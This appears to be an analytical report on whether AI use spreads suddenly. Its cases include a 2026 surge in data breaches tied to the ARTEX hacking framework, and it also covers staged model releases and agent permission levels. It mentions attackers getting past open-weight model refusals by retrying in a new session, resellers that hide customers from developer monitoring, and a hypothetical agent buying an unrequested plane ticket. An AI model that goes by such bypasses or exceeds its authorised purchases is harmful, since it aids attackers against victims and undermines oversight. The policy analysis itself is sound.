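The regulator received 2,094 reports in six and a half months, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year (Nippon.com staff, 2026, *Double Trouble*). Reports of leaked personal data also rose in South Korea, which by late November had received more than twice as many as in all of 2025 (유, 2026, *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*). However, a yearly total cannot show when the increase began.

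### Did attacks jump?

Japanese reports per day grew by about 8% a month from April to August, by a third in September, and then fivefold in early October. That increase is far larger than the test for sudden diffusion requires, and it began in the month the British officials named.

The test also requires faster growth to last, and these figures stop on October 16. If breaches stayed at the October level, Japan would fail the test because growth had fallen back, as it did for Claude Code's share of public commits, even though companies would still face five times as many breaches as in September. The British and American warnings suggest that attacks remained common into late November, but without counts they cannot show that growth continued.

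A more direct measure of AI use is the number of ARTEX control panels left visible on the internet. ThreatRoundup reported that a search of records from June 1 to November 24 found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the program. The total therefore grew about tenfold in under seven weeks. But the program was new, so there is no earlier growth rate to compare this with, and some of the panels belonged to researchers and security teams. Many of them probably installed it because of news coverage of the attacks. Some of the surge may reflect curiosity, as with AutoGPT's stars.

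Reported breaches in Japan jumped suddenly at about the same time as use of one AI hacking tool rose steeply. The increased use of the tool probably contributed to the jump, but nobody has shown how much. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office called the use of AI in these attacks only a possibility.

### Could the rise be in the reporting?

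On October 7, in the middle of the 16 days, the Japanese regulator published a warning about large data leaks. The notice, 個人情報保護委員会's *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表（令和８年10月７日）* (2026), may have prompted companies to search their records and find older break-ins. One attack can also produce many reports. If a company stores its customers' data with a contractor, both may report the same breach, and an attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its clients.

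These effects would have to be very large to explain the jump. At twice the earlier growth rate, Japan would have received about 190 reports in those 16 days, so more than three-quarters of the 830 would have to be duplicates, old break-ins or reports that companies would not normally have made. Leaks affecting more than a million people are also hard to overlook, and the daily rate of those reports rose about eightfold from September, even faster than the total. Duplicates are the more serious concern, because a breach at one large contractor could account for several of the 22.

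AI may also have made attacks easier to notice. The agent frameworks try many things quickly, which leaves many traces. Suppose companies discover one in four break-ins by careful human hackers but nearly every break-in by an agent. If hackers switched to agents without breaking in any more often, reports would rise almost fourfold. The real detection rates are unknown, and reports rose by more than that, but easier detection could explain a good part of the rise.

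In Britain and the United States, investigators may also have become better at recognising the use of AI in attacks. After the FBI published the signs of an ARTEX attack, security teams could identify attacks they would previously have attributed to a person with a scanner. This cannot explain the Japanese figures, which include every reported breach regardless of cause.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

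According to the NCSC, attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes NCSC officials as saying that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". But attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The FBI reports that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours.

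This is a good reason to doubt that AI had invented new kinds of attack, but it doesn't count against a sudden spread. A fall in price can raise use as abruptly as a new ability can. If an attack takes $1,000 of a skilled hacker's time and brings in $300 on average, nobody would bother. If an agent can make the same attack for $20, every company of that kind suddenly becomes worth attacking, even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often.

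Many organisations had also left known flaws unrepaired for years. Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* describes a ransomware attack that involved an AI agent and began with an exposed system for which a fix already existed. In the model described earlier, these unrepaired systems were a backlog, and an easy way to search for them made many attacks practical in a short time.

### The part played by open-weight models

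An attacker can run an open-weight model on rented or stolen computers, where its developer cannot see the requests or cut off access. These models' safeguards are also weak. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said attackers using models such as China's DeepSeek could get past a refusal by starting a new session and trying again. Johnson reports that in one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and after 90 minutes it had found and exploited a well-known type of database flaw.

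Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated a gap of about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

The estimates differ mainly because Raschka measured general ability. He used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the best closed models available to the public. A model can come close to the leaders on average and still be well behind in one skill. The estimates were also made seven weeks apart, and a single new release can shorten the gap immediately. Developers restrict access to some models with strong cyber abilities, so a comparison with public models may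 also understate how far ahead the best closed models are at hacking.

Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to what attackers could do. It implies that open-weight models in mid-October 2026 were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of March or April. If the gap was the same earlier in the year, open-weight models would have matched the closed models used in the 2025 espionage campaign by about April 2026. The rise in attacks began about five months later.

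This delay suggests that the models were already good enough before the rise, and Loui also described the models that attackers used as older ones. ARTEX appeared shortly before the rise, and the FBI says it lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. Like the shared connector in the example of the 600 uses, it made an existing capability available to many people who could not have built a framework themselves.

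The timing does not rule out that newer models contributed. The espionage group had the skill to correct its model's mistakes, but a beginner may need a model that makes fewer. The NCSC named five frameworks besides ARTEX, so no single program can explain the whole rise.

Some attackers used closed models rather than open-weight ones. Alongside cheap open models, the British officials mentioned "illegal API resellers", which sell access to closed models through accounts that may be stolen or in false names. The developer can still monitor and close these accounts, but the reseller hides the real customer, who can move to another reseller. Nobody has published what share of the attacks used each kind of model. If most attackers bought access to closed models, stricter account checks could stop many of them, at least until they switched to a model they could download.

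### How quickly defenders could respond

Defenders had the same frameworks, which developers had originally built for them. They could use the same models as attackers, or better ones, and find weaknesses about as quickly. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that participants in a UK government trial of frontier models recorded 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that exposed services to attack. One department turned a security audit covering hundreds of services into instructions that a model could reuse on other systems.

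Repairing the weaknesses takes longer. An organisation has to test a fix before installing it, because a faulty one can stop a service from working. Johnson notes that several large outages in the United States that autumn seem to have come partly from a rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Defenders also have to deal with every weakness, because an attacker needs only one that they overlooked.

Letting an agent respond to an attack without human approval is harder still. An attacker's agent can guess wrong a thousand times with little consequence. But if a defender's agent decides 1,000 times a day whether to cut off a computer and is wrong 1% of the time, it makes ten mistakes a day, any of which could disconnect a hospital ward or a payment system. Having a person approve each decision is safer but slow, and some attackers gain privileged access in under three hours.

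In July 2026 the NCSC still described defence by AI agents as a vision for the future, according to Futurescot. In September its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, warned that autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. But by early December the FBI was asking organisations to contain attacks automatically, while keeping human approval for payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

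Many of the measures that would have helped required no AI. The NCSC wrote that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and the Japanese government traced several of the breaches to poor basic security (梅林, 2026, *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*). But these organisations had known about such measures for years without adopting them, an example of the slow adaptation Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and cheap attacks can exploit that delay.

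Defenders may not have long to catch up. On December 1 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, attackers could download one of similar ability by the middle of 2027 and run it with frameworks that already exist.

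## Why use jumped in some cases and not in others

In this comparison, a jump means a sharp rise in growth, even where the figures don't show how long it lasted. None of the seven cases clearly passes the test for sudden diffusion. Reported breaches in Japan rose the most, but the figures stop too early to show whether the faster growth lasted. Claude Code and Tesla's supervised software are borderline, and the other cases show no jump or only a possible one at a single company.

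| Case | Built early | Missing at first | Last to arrive | Change in growth of use | How much of it people used | Who could start or stop the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Magic | Agent language, network, handheld device | Shops, customers, fast connections, software able to read ordinary web pages | Software able to read ordinary web pages | No lasting rise | Almost none | AT&T, which closed the network |
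| Long-distance fibre | Cables between cities | Fast home connections, online video | Home connections | No jump | Much of it, years later | Companies that connected homes |
| 3G | Licences and networks | Cheap data, faster links, better phones | Different parts in different places | No jump in Hong Kong; a possible one at T-Mobile in the Netherlands | Nearly all, after an upgrade | Mobile operators, through prices and phone sales |
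| Agent frameworks of 2023 and 2024 | Planning loops, plug-ins, MCP | Reliable models | Reliable models | A brief craze for AutoGPT; a possible jump in MCP tool calls in 2026 | The basic loop and MCP | OpenAI for its plug-ins; each user for AutoGPT |
| Coding agents | Version control, command lines, tests | Reliable models | Reliable models | Borderline for Claude Code; steadier for all agents together | Nearly all | Programmers, employers and model developers |
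| Tesla's cars | Cameras, sensors, computers | Reliable software, stronger computers | Reliable software, still missing for customers' cars | Borderline for supervised driving; no jump for driverless travel | About one car in six, with a driver watching | Tesla, and regulators in some places |
| Hacking tools | Scanners, stolen passwords | A capable model, an easy agent framework | Probably the framework | Fivefold rise in Japanese breach reports within weeks | Nearly all | Nobody, once people had copies of the framework and an open-weight model |

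The clearest historical example of a jump in use was the burst of internet traffic that came with the web in 1995 and 1996, before most of the fibre was laid. People reached the web with computers and telephone lines they had bought for other purposes. Coding agents and hacking tools also relied on software that people already used for other work.

### Conditions for a jump

On this evidence, use seems to jump only if the infrastructure fits it and the people who decide whether to try it lose little if the attempt fails. A jump is also much more likely if the last missing part reaches many people at once, whether or not that part is a better model.

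How well the infrastructure fit its eventual use explains much of the difference between General Magic and coding agents. Telescript needed special software on every computer its agents visited, whereas coding agents use tools that programmers already had. Tesla, like General Magic, designed for a use that did not exist yet, and part of its hardware turned out not to fit. The companies that built fibre and 3G networks also guessed wrong about demand, but their networks were still useful because they could carry any kind of data. Builders who cannot foresee the use are therefore safer with general capacity than with a detailed design. Somebody else may also build the infrastructure that fits, as happened when AI agents began reading ordinary web pages without using Telescript.

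The best evidence about how the consequences of failure affect adoption comes from Tesla, because the same cars can run with or without supervision. Growth of the supervised software, whose mistakes a driver can correct, sped up in 2026, while no customer's car drove unsupervised. In hacking, the victim bears the harm of a successful attack, and the attacker loses very little from a failed one. So a dangerous use can spread quickly if the danger falls on other people. Low risk to the user is not enough for a use to spread, though. AutoGPT was free to try and easy to abandon, and most people who tried it probably did abandon it.

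Use jumped in coding agents and hacking, where the last missing part reached everyone within days of its release. For coding agents, that part was capability. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote in February that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". That overstates the change, because Claude Code's pull requests were already growing by 35% a month in the autumn. In hacking, the models were probably good enough months before attacks rose, and the last part was an easy framework. For fibre, the last part was home broadband, but companies had to connect one household at a time, and traffic never jumped. Tesla's older cars will have the same problem, because each needs a new computer.

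Even a part that people buy one at a time can make traffic jump if each buyer uses it heavily enough. T-Mobile's Dutch data traffic rose 6.6-fold in the second half of 2008. If iPhone users consumed 35 times as much data as other customers, about one in six existing data customers switching to an iPhone would have produced that rise, even with no new data customers.

Whether many uses need the same level of capability matters less. Driving is close to the ideal example, since one sufficiently reliable version of the software would make driverless travel possible in millions of cars at once, but driverless travel has not jumped. Coding tasks vary much more in difficulty, even when they are equally long, yet use of coding agents rose steeply. Similar requirements make a jump larger if it happens, but they don't make it happen sooner.

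Permits and reorganisation mostly affect who can take part. Tesla had few driverless cars in Texas even while the state required no permit for them, so the lack of a permit requirement was not enough to make use jump. But when attackers and defenders had access to the same models and frameworks in the autumn of 2026, attackers put them to use faster, partly because defenders had to test every repair before installing it. A jump can start among people who need nobody's permission while large organisations are still deciding what to do.

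### Electric motors and the delay before effects

Economists' standard example of slow reorganisation is the electric motor, largely because of work by the economic historian Paul David. A typical factory in the early 1880s had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected every machine to the shafts, which turned all day however many machines were in use. Devine (1983) recounts in *From Shafts to Wires* that the first factories to buy motors usually replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

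A motor of this kind was easy to install, like Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, but it left the factory working much as before. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and rewire one department without stopping the others, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Many owners waited decades because their old factories still worked and replacing them was not profitable. Power from electricity companies also did not get much cheaper until around the First World War.

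Motor use in American factories grew fastest in the decades before the 1920s, but factories gained most from motors during the 1920s. Figures in the two papers imply that motor capacity grew by about 26% a year from 1889 to 1919, but by only about 8% a year in the 1920s. Output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

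This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how long reorganisation takes, but not their expectation that organisations will finish at different times. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major manufacturing industry groups. Owners in all of them had cheaper power and a good climate for investment. They also had to pay much more for labour, since the end of mass immigration from Europe had helped push hourly wages, relative to prices, 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation. A shared pressure such as a labour shortage could similarly push many companies to reorganise around AI in the same few years, even if each has been slow until then.

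Coding agents may be at an earlier stage of this process. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. Suppose developers spend a share *f* of their time writing code, agents make that part eight times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The overall gain is then:

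overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/8)

A gain of 30% implies that developers spent about 26% of their time coding (*f*), which is plausible, since earlier studies found shares between 9% and 61%. If agents wrote code instantly, the gain would rise only to 36%. The calculation probably exaggerates how much faster coding has become, because agents tend to write longer code and users throw some of it away. In another dataset that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits. The formula also assumes that agents will never speed up testing or decisions about what to build. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a version of that assumption, arguing that people will keep making the important decisions and remain accountable for the result, but better models are most likely to weaken this part of their case.

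### How the three predictions did

Christiano's argument fits hacking best, although he did not discuss that case. Attacks rose soon after someone published an easy-to-use framework for models that were probably already good enough. This is close to the "dry tinder" he described. Fibre and 3G fit more loosely. Use of both grew without a general jump, as his argument predicts when infrastructure exists early.

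Building infrastructure early does not always prevent a sudden rise in use. Programmers had the tools for coding agents ready, and use still sped up when the models improved. Christiano allowed for this in the 2023 post that contains his argument, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wrote that technical factors, more than investment, would largely decide whether agents succeeded. He noted that several people had independently discovered step-by-step reasoning within two months of GPT-3's release. It did not spread widely at first, partly because few people had access to the model and partly because the method did not yet work very well. Better infrastructure would have fixed only the access problem.

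Aschenbrenner was right about the start of the boom he predicted. Coding agents needed little integration, and use of Claude Code rose steeply once they could finish longer tasks. But he also expected a jump in economic value, and eight times as much code led to only 30% more releases. The late adopters had also not caught up by April 2026. It is too early to call him wrong, because Situational Awareness predicts something like a drop-in worker by 2027. But the history of motors shows that a replacement can be easy to install and still add little until people rearrange the work around it.

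Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions were most accurate about AI's effects and least accurate about its use. Driverless cars have spread slowly, companies adopted coding agents at very different speeds, and extra code has turned into few extra releases. Hacking is the main evidence against their view. *AGI is not a milestone* claims in its subtitle that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, but Japan's breaches, which leaked people's data, were a sudden impact. The claim is still literally correct if a framework, rather than a capability threshold, set off the breaches. Two years of figures cannot settle Narayanan and Kapoor's larger prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

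Narayanan and Kapoor's view is the best basis for planning when the work happens inside large organisations, but it is a poor guide to what individuals will do with a cheap tool, especially if they bear none of the harm.

### How much seven cases can show

Jumps are probably rarer than the table suggests, because all of its cases have known outcomes and people remember some outcomes better than others. General Magic is well documented for a failed company because several of its employees later became famous. Hundreds of other platforms probably closed without anyone writing their history. Suppose that 5% of platforms built early lead to a jump, and that writers cover all of those but only a tenth of the rest. Jumps would then make up about a third of the cases a later reader could find.

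Seven cases are also too few to separate the conditions. Five conditions that can each hold or fail make 32 combinations, and the table covers seven at most. Coding agents fit their infrastructure, cost little to try and needed no permit, so we cannot tell from their growth how much each condition contributed. Coding agents, MCP and hacking tools are not independent cases either, because all three drew on the same generation of models and a single improvement in those models could have affected them all. The comparison within Tesla is more reliable because much else stays the same, though the two services still differ in price and legal liability.

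The measurements are also uneven. Subscriber numbers for PersonaLink are missing, and the best evidence on hacking is one regulator's count from one country. Whether Claude Code and Tesla's supervised software pass the test depends on small choices about dates. Anyone who checks enough series will find a few that double by chance.

### How common jumps are in other technologies

Larger surveys avoid some of these problems, although none measures exactly the same thing. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in areas such as bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. The researchers looked for single advances worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate and found them in 20 of the trends. In 12, at least one advance was worth a century or more and stood out clearly from the earlier trend. These shares are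 upper limits, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Most of the trends describe performance, and the jumps were concentrated in measures that only weakly reflect overall usefulness. Thirteen of 16 trends in single features of products, such as the height of buildings, had a jump of at least ten years. Among measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, only two of six did. Penicillin caused no such jump in the decline of American deaths from syphilis. This pattern is a reason to expect jumps in use to be rarer than jumps in benchmark scores.

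Of these trends, book production in Western Europe is the closest to a measure of use. After the printing press arrived, production doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, so the growth rate rose about 2.4-fold. The test for sudden diffusion is meant to detect this kind of change, but the data points are 50 or 100 years apart, so they cannot show whether it happened within six months.

AI Impacts also requires a much larger jump from anything that already grows quickly. Japan's breach reports had been growing by 8% a month, so their fivefold rise in early October equaled about 21 months of earlier growth. To count as a ten-year jump, they would have had to rise about 10,000-fold. The survey's percentages therefore can't be used as the odds that a given AI tool will spread suddenly.

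Economists have better data on use, but they mostly study when a technology reaches a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies arrived faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years.

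These averages are a poor forecast for software. A country needed power stations before it could use electric motors, but anyone with an internet connection could download ARTEX on the day it appeared. Use of a technology can also grow rapidly even after a long wait for it to arrive. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reports a more relevant finding, that rich and poor countries now adopt technologies at closer dates but differ more in how widely they use them. AI could follow the same pattern, becoming available everywhere at once but being used far more in some places than in others.

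The usual model of diffusion also explains why growth so rarely speeds up. In that model, the number of users *N* follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling *K*, and percentage growth depends on how much room is left:

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *r* is the growth rate when almost nobody uses the technology yet. As *N* rises, the growth rate can only fall, so a technology that follows this curve can never pass the test. British broadband lines and 3G connections followed it, but technologies often don't. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the curve doesn't fit once the data include how intensively people use a technology.

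Growth can double only if *K* or *r* rises. Raising the ceiling, *K*, is enough only if use has already reached at least half of the old ceiling, because below that level growth is already more than half of its maximum, *r*. This may have happened in hacking, where the working time of skilled people limited the number of attacks until an easy framework removed the limit. It is a less likely explanation for Claude Code, which was growing quickly before the jump and showed no sign of nearing a ceiling. Better models probably raised *r* for Claude Code, because more of the programmers who tried an agent kept using it.

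## Releasing models in stages when the tools already exist

If a better model can make use grow faster within weeks, developers have more control before they release it than after, when they have little time to react. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first, or gives everyone a weaker version, and looks for problems before going further. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as a chance to watch for malicious use and study possible harms, and estimates that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

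Suppose a developer gives a model to ten times as many people at the next stage of a release. If most of them still have to build tools to use it, use rises over the following months. If the tools already exist, use can rise tenfold within days. The developer then learns about problems much sooner, but the problems also start doing harm sooner.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. At first it released only the smallest of four sizes, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate someone in an email or fill social media with abuse. It released the second in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

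Outside researchers studied the model during those nine months. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the second size at 6.07 out of 10, the third at 6.72 and the largest at 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their own ideology.

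*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI watched online forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2. Some people discussed misusing it, but they seemed to lack the skill, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The immediate risk seemed minimal, partly because building GPT-2 into a working malicious product would be slow. OpenAI could therefore spend nine months watching, because the infrastructure for misuse was missing. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that an easy-to-use interface could let unskilled people misuse such models, and that it was hard to predict when one might appear. ARTEX, the 2026 hacking framework, was an interface of this kind.

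By August 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version over five times as large as OpenAI's biggest. OpenAI still completed the stages, to give future developers a full example of a staged release. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also released a model in stages, praised the intent but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

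The lack of misuse does not show that the delay prevented any. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, and OpenAI expected the danger to grow as such models became more coherent.

### The restricted models of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a more serious case, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and hackers already had most of the tools to use it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave it to a group of companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026). They could use it to find flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says the aim was to let defenders strengthen their software and share what they learned. By June, about 150 organisations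 had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

Nine weeks after the preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company had recently considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards used for this release. When someone asks the public version, Fable 5, about certain risky topics, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without some of these safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

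Anthropic kept this division in later versions. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

So Anthropic began by restricting the whole model and then restricted only some of its uses. A programmer could use Fable 5's full coding ability on the first day, with familiar tools, while hackers were supposed to get no more help than before. This burdens ordinary users much less than withholding the model, but the safeguards have to work, because the public version still has the dangerous abilities. The safeguards also inconvenience some honest users. Anthropic reported that they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. If they took effect in 4% of sessions and only one session in 10,000 was malicious,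 at least 399 of every 400 affected sessions would be harmless.

The head start helps defenders only if they have time to install fixes as well as find flaws. Anthropic says its models have helped secure critical software. But nine weeks is short for an organisation that must test every fix before installing it, and much of the world's software belongs to organisations that were not among the 150.

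### Stages by user, permission and connector

Giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations is a way of staging its release by user. A developer can also stage an agent's release by permission, for example by giving everyone an agent that prepares payments but requiring a person to approve each one. Or it can stage the release by connector, giving the agent access to a calendar first and a bank account months later.

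*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which several parties could have set such limits. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The company that ran the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it buy anything, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent.

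*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out five levels of permission according to the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user plans the work and asks the agent for help with parts of it.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and feedback while the agent leads.
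4. As an approver, the user only signs off on important actions or helps when the agent is stuck.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off but cannot otherwise intervene.

Developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They can require a very capable agent to get approval before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple job. The essay treats access to tools as also a separate choice. An agent that can use only a calculator can do little damage even if it runs unsupervised all day.

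Approval has an advantage over a small trial because the agent can work with its real tools for many customers, and when somebody rejects a bad action, the developer can learn about the mistake before it does any harm. But people may approve actions without reading them, which the essay calls rubber stamping. Rejections would then fall, and the developer might mistake this for improvement in the agent and move to the next stage.

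Approval also limits how fast use can grow, because it takes people's time. If a company's agent proposes 1,000 payments a day and each takes a minute to check, the checks take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day. Removing the checks could let use jump without a new model or new users. People who set their own permissions tend to loosen them gradually, as Claude Code's users did over hundreds of sessions. But if a developer changes the default for everyone, many users could switch on the same day, as ChatGPT's users did with reasoning models.

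Staging a model's release by connector works best when each connector does something narrow. An agent with no way to send money cannot be tricked into sending it. But a coding agent with an unrestricted command line can reach almost anything its user's computer can, so withholding individual connectors from it achieves little.

The essay proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and setting, and adding a tool could invalidate it. This is sensible, since an agent that is safe with a calendar may not be safe with a database. But keeping certificates current would be a lot of work. Anthropic's directory grew by nearly four connectors a day in the first half of 2026, so an agent with access to all of them would have needed a new certificate almost constantly. The essay suggests a faster procedure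 for minor changes, but somebody would still have to decide which changes are minor.

### What six days of use can reveal

How long should a stage last? For accidental failures, there is a simple way to estimate it. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of tasks, independently each time, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* tasks is:

chance of seeing a failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a 95% chance of finding a failure, *n* has to be about 3/*p*, the same rule that applies to deaths per mile in driverless cars. So a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 tasks to find. The table compares a stage in which ready-made tools let the first users run 50,000 tasks a day with one in which they work by hand and run 500.

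| Failure occurs once in | Tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at 50,000 tasks a day | Time at 500 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | 3,000 | About an hour and a half | 6 days |
| 100,000 tasks | 300,000 | 6 days | 20 months |
| 10 million tasks | 30 million | 20 months | 164 years |

Early tools make a short trial far more informative and skipping one riskier. In a trial that runs 50,000 tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks happens every two days on average. If the developer needs six days to notice it and two more to fix it, it affects about four users. If the developer instead releases the model to everyone and they run 50 million tasks a day, the same failure happens 500 times a day, or 1,000 times before a two-day repair is finished.

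After 300,000 trial tasks without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. But at 50 million tasks a day, that could still mean almost 500 failures daily.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices the failure. The agent that reserved the wrong library book in 2024 produced a normal confirmation, and a busy user might not have checked it. If users report only one failure in ten, finding a failure takes 3 million tasks, or 60 days instead of six.

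Misuse is harder to find this way, because it depends on who has the model. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal. A trial with 1,000 accounts chosen at random has less than a 10% chance of including any of them. If the developer vets the accounts, the chance is close to zero, however many tasks they run. The 150 organisations that tested Mythos Preview could show what the model was able to do, but revealed very little about what criminals would try.

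*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board choose the early users, so that they cover a wider range of uses. This wider range would help uncover unexpected but legitimate uses. Auditors would also be freer to report bad results if the developer could not take away their access. A board is no more likely than a developer to give criminals a dangerous model, so developers have to look for misuse in other ways, such as hiring people to imitate attackers.

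Some harms come to light only after the trial ends. If an agent enters a wrong figure in a company's accounts, an auditor may not find it until a year later, and running more tasks a day during the trial would not make the audit happen sooner.

Other problems appear only when many people use the same agent. Suppose an agent holds tables at three restaurants while its user decides where to eat. Nobody notices if one diner in a thousand has such an agent, but if half of them do, restaurants look fully booked while many of their tables stay empty. Counting successful tasks in a trial would not reveal this problem, because every agent works as intended. The developer could learn more by giving the agent to most people in one city than by giving it to the same number of people spread across a country.

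### When a delay stops helping

A developer can hold a dangerous capability back only while people have no other way to get it. Stability AI planned to run its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers before letting people download it, but the model leaked 12 days into that first stage. Even without a leak, open-weight models match the best closed ones at hacking after about six to seven months. Mythos Preview was released in April 2026, so at that pace open-weight models would have matched it in October or November. If a rival releases a similar model before then, the developer has less time.

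Waiting also lets unused capability build up. In the example of the 600 uses, a developer that withheld its models for two months and then released the newest one would make all 600 possible on the same day. A long delay can therefore cause the kind of jump that staging is meant to prevent.

The main argument for frequent public releases is that when each model is only slightly better than the last, people discover its faults while the stakes are still fairly low and have time to change their habits. OpenAI hoped that the staged release of GPT-2 would teach the public to be a little more suspicious of what they read. The argument is strongest for ordinary uses, where a mistake mostly affects the person who made it. It is weaker for hacking, since attackers also learn from each release and their victims may not adapt in time. Releasing a model widely while restricting its most dangerous uses,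 as Anthropic did with Fable 5, keeps most of the benefit for ordinary users and gives attackers less help.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that dangerous capabilities will spread eventually, so what matters is what people do before then. Toner calls the time between a capability appearing in the best models and in widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, everyone can see what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, Toner's suggestions include training the people who run critical infrastructure and putting the best models into defensive software. For biological weapons, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

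Toner's argument depends on the difference between the best model available and a fixed level of ability. The best model costs more to train each year, so governments can hope to keep track of the few companies that can afford one. But any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

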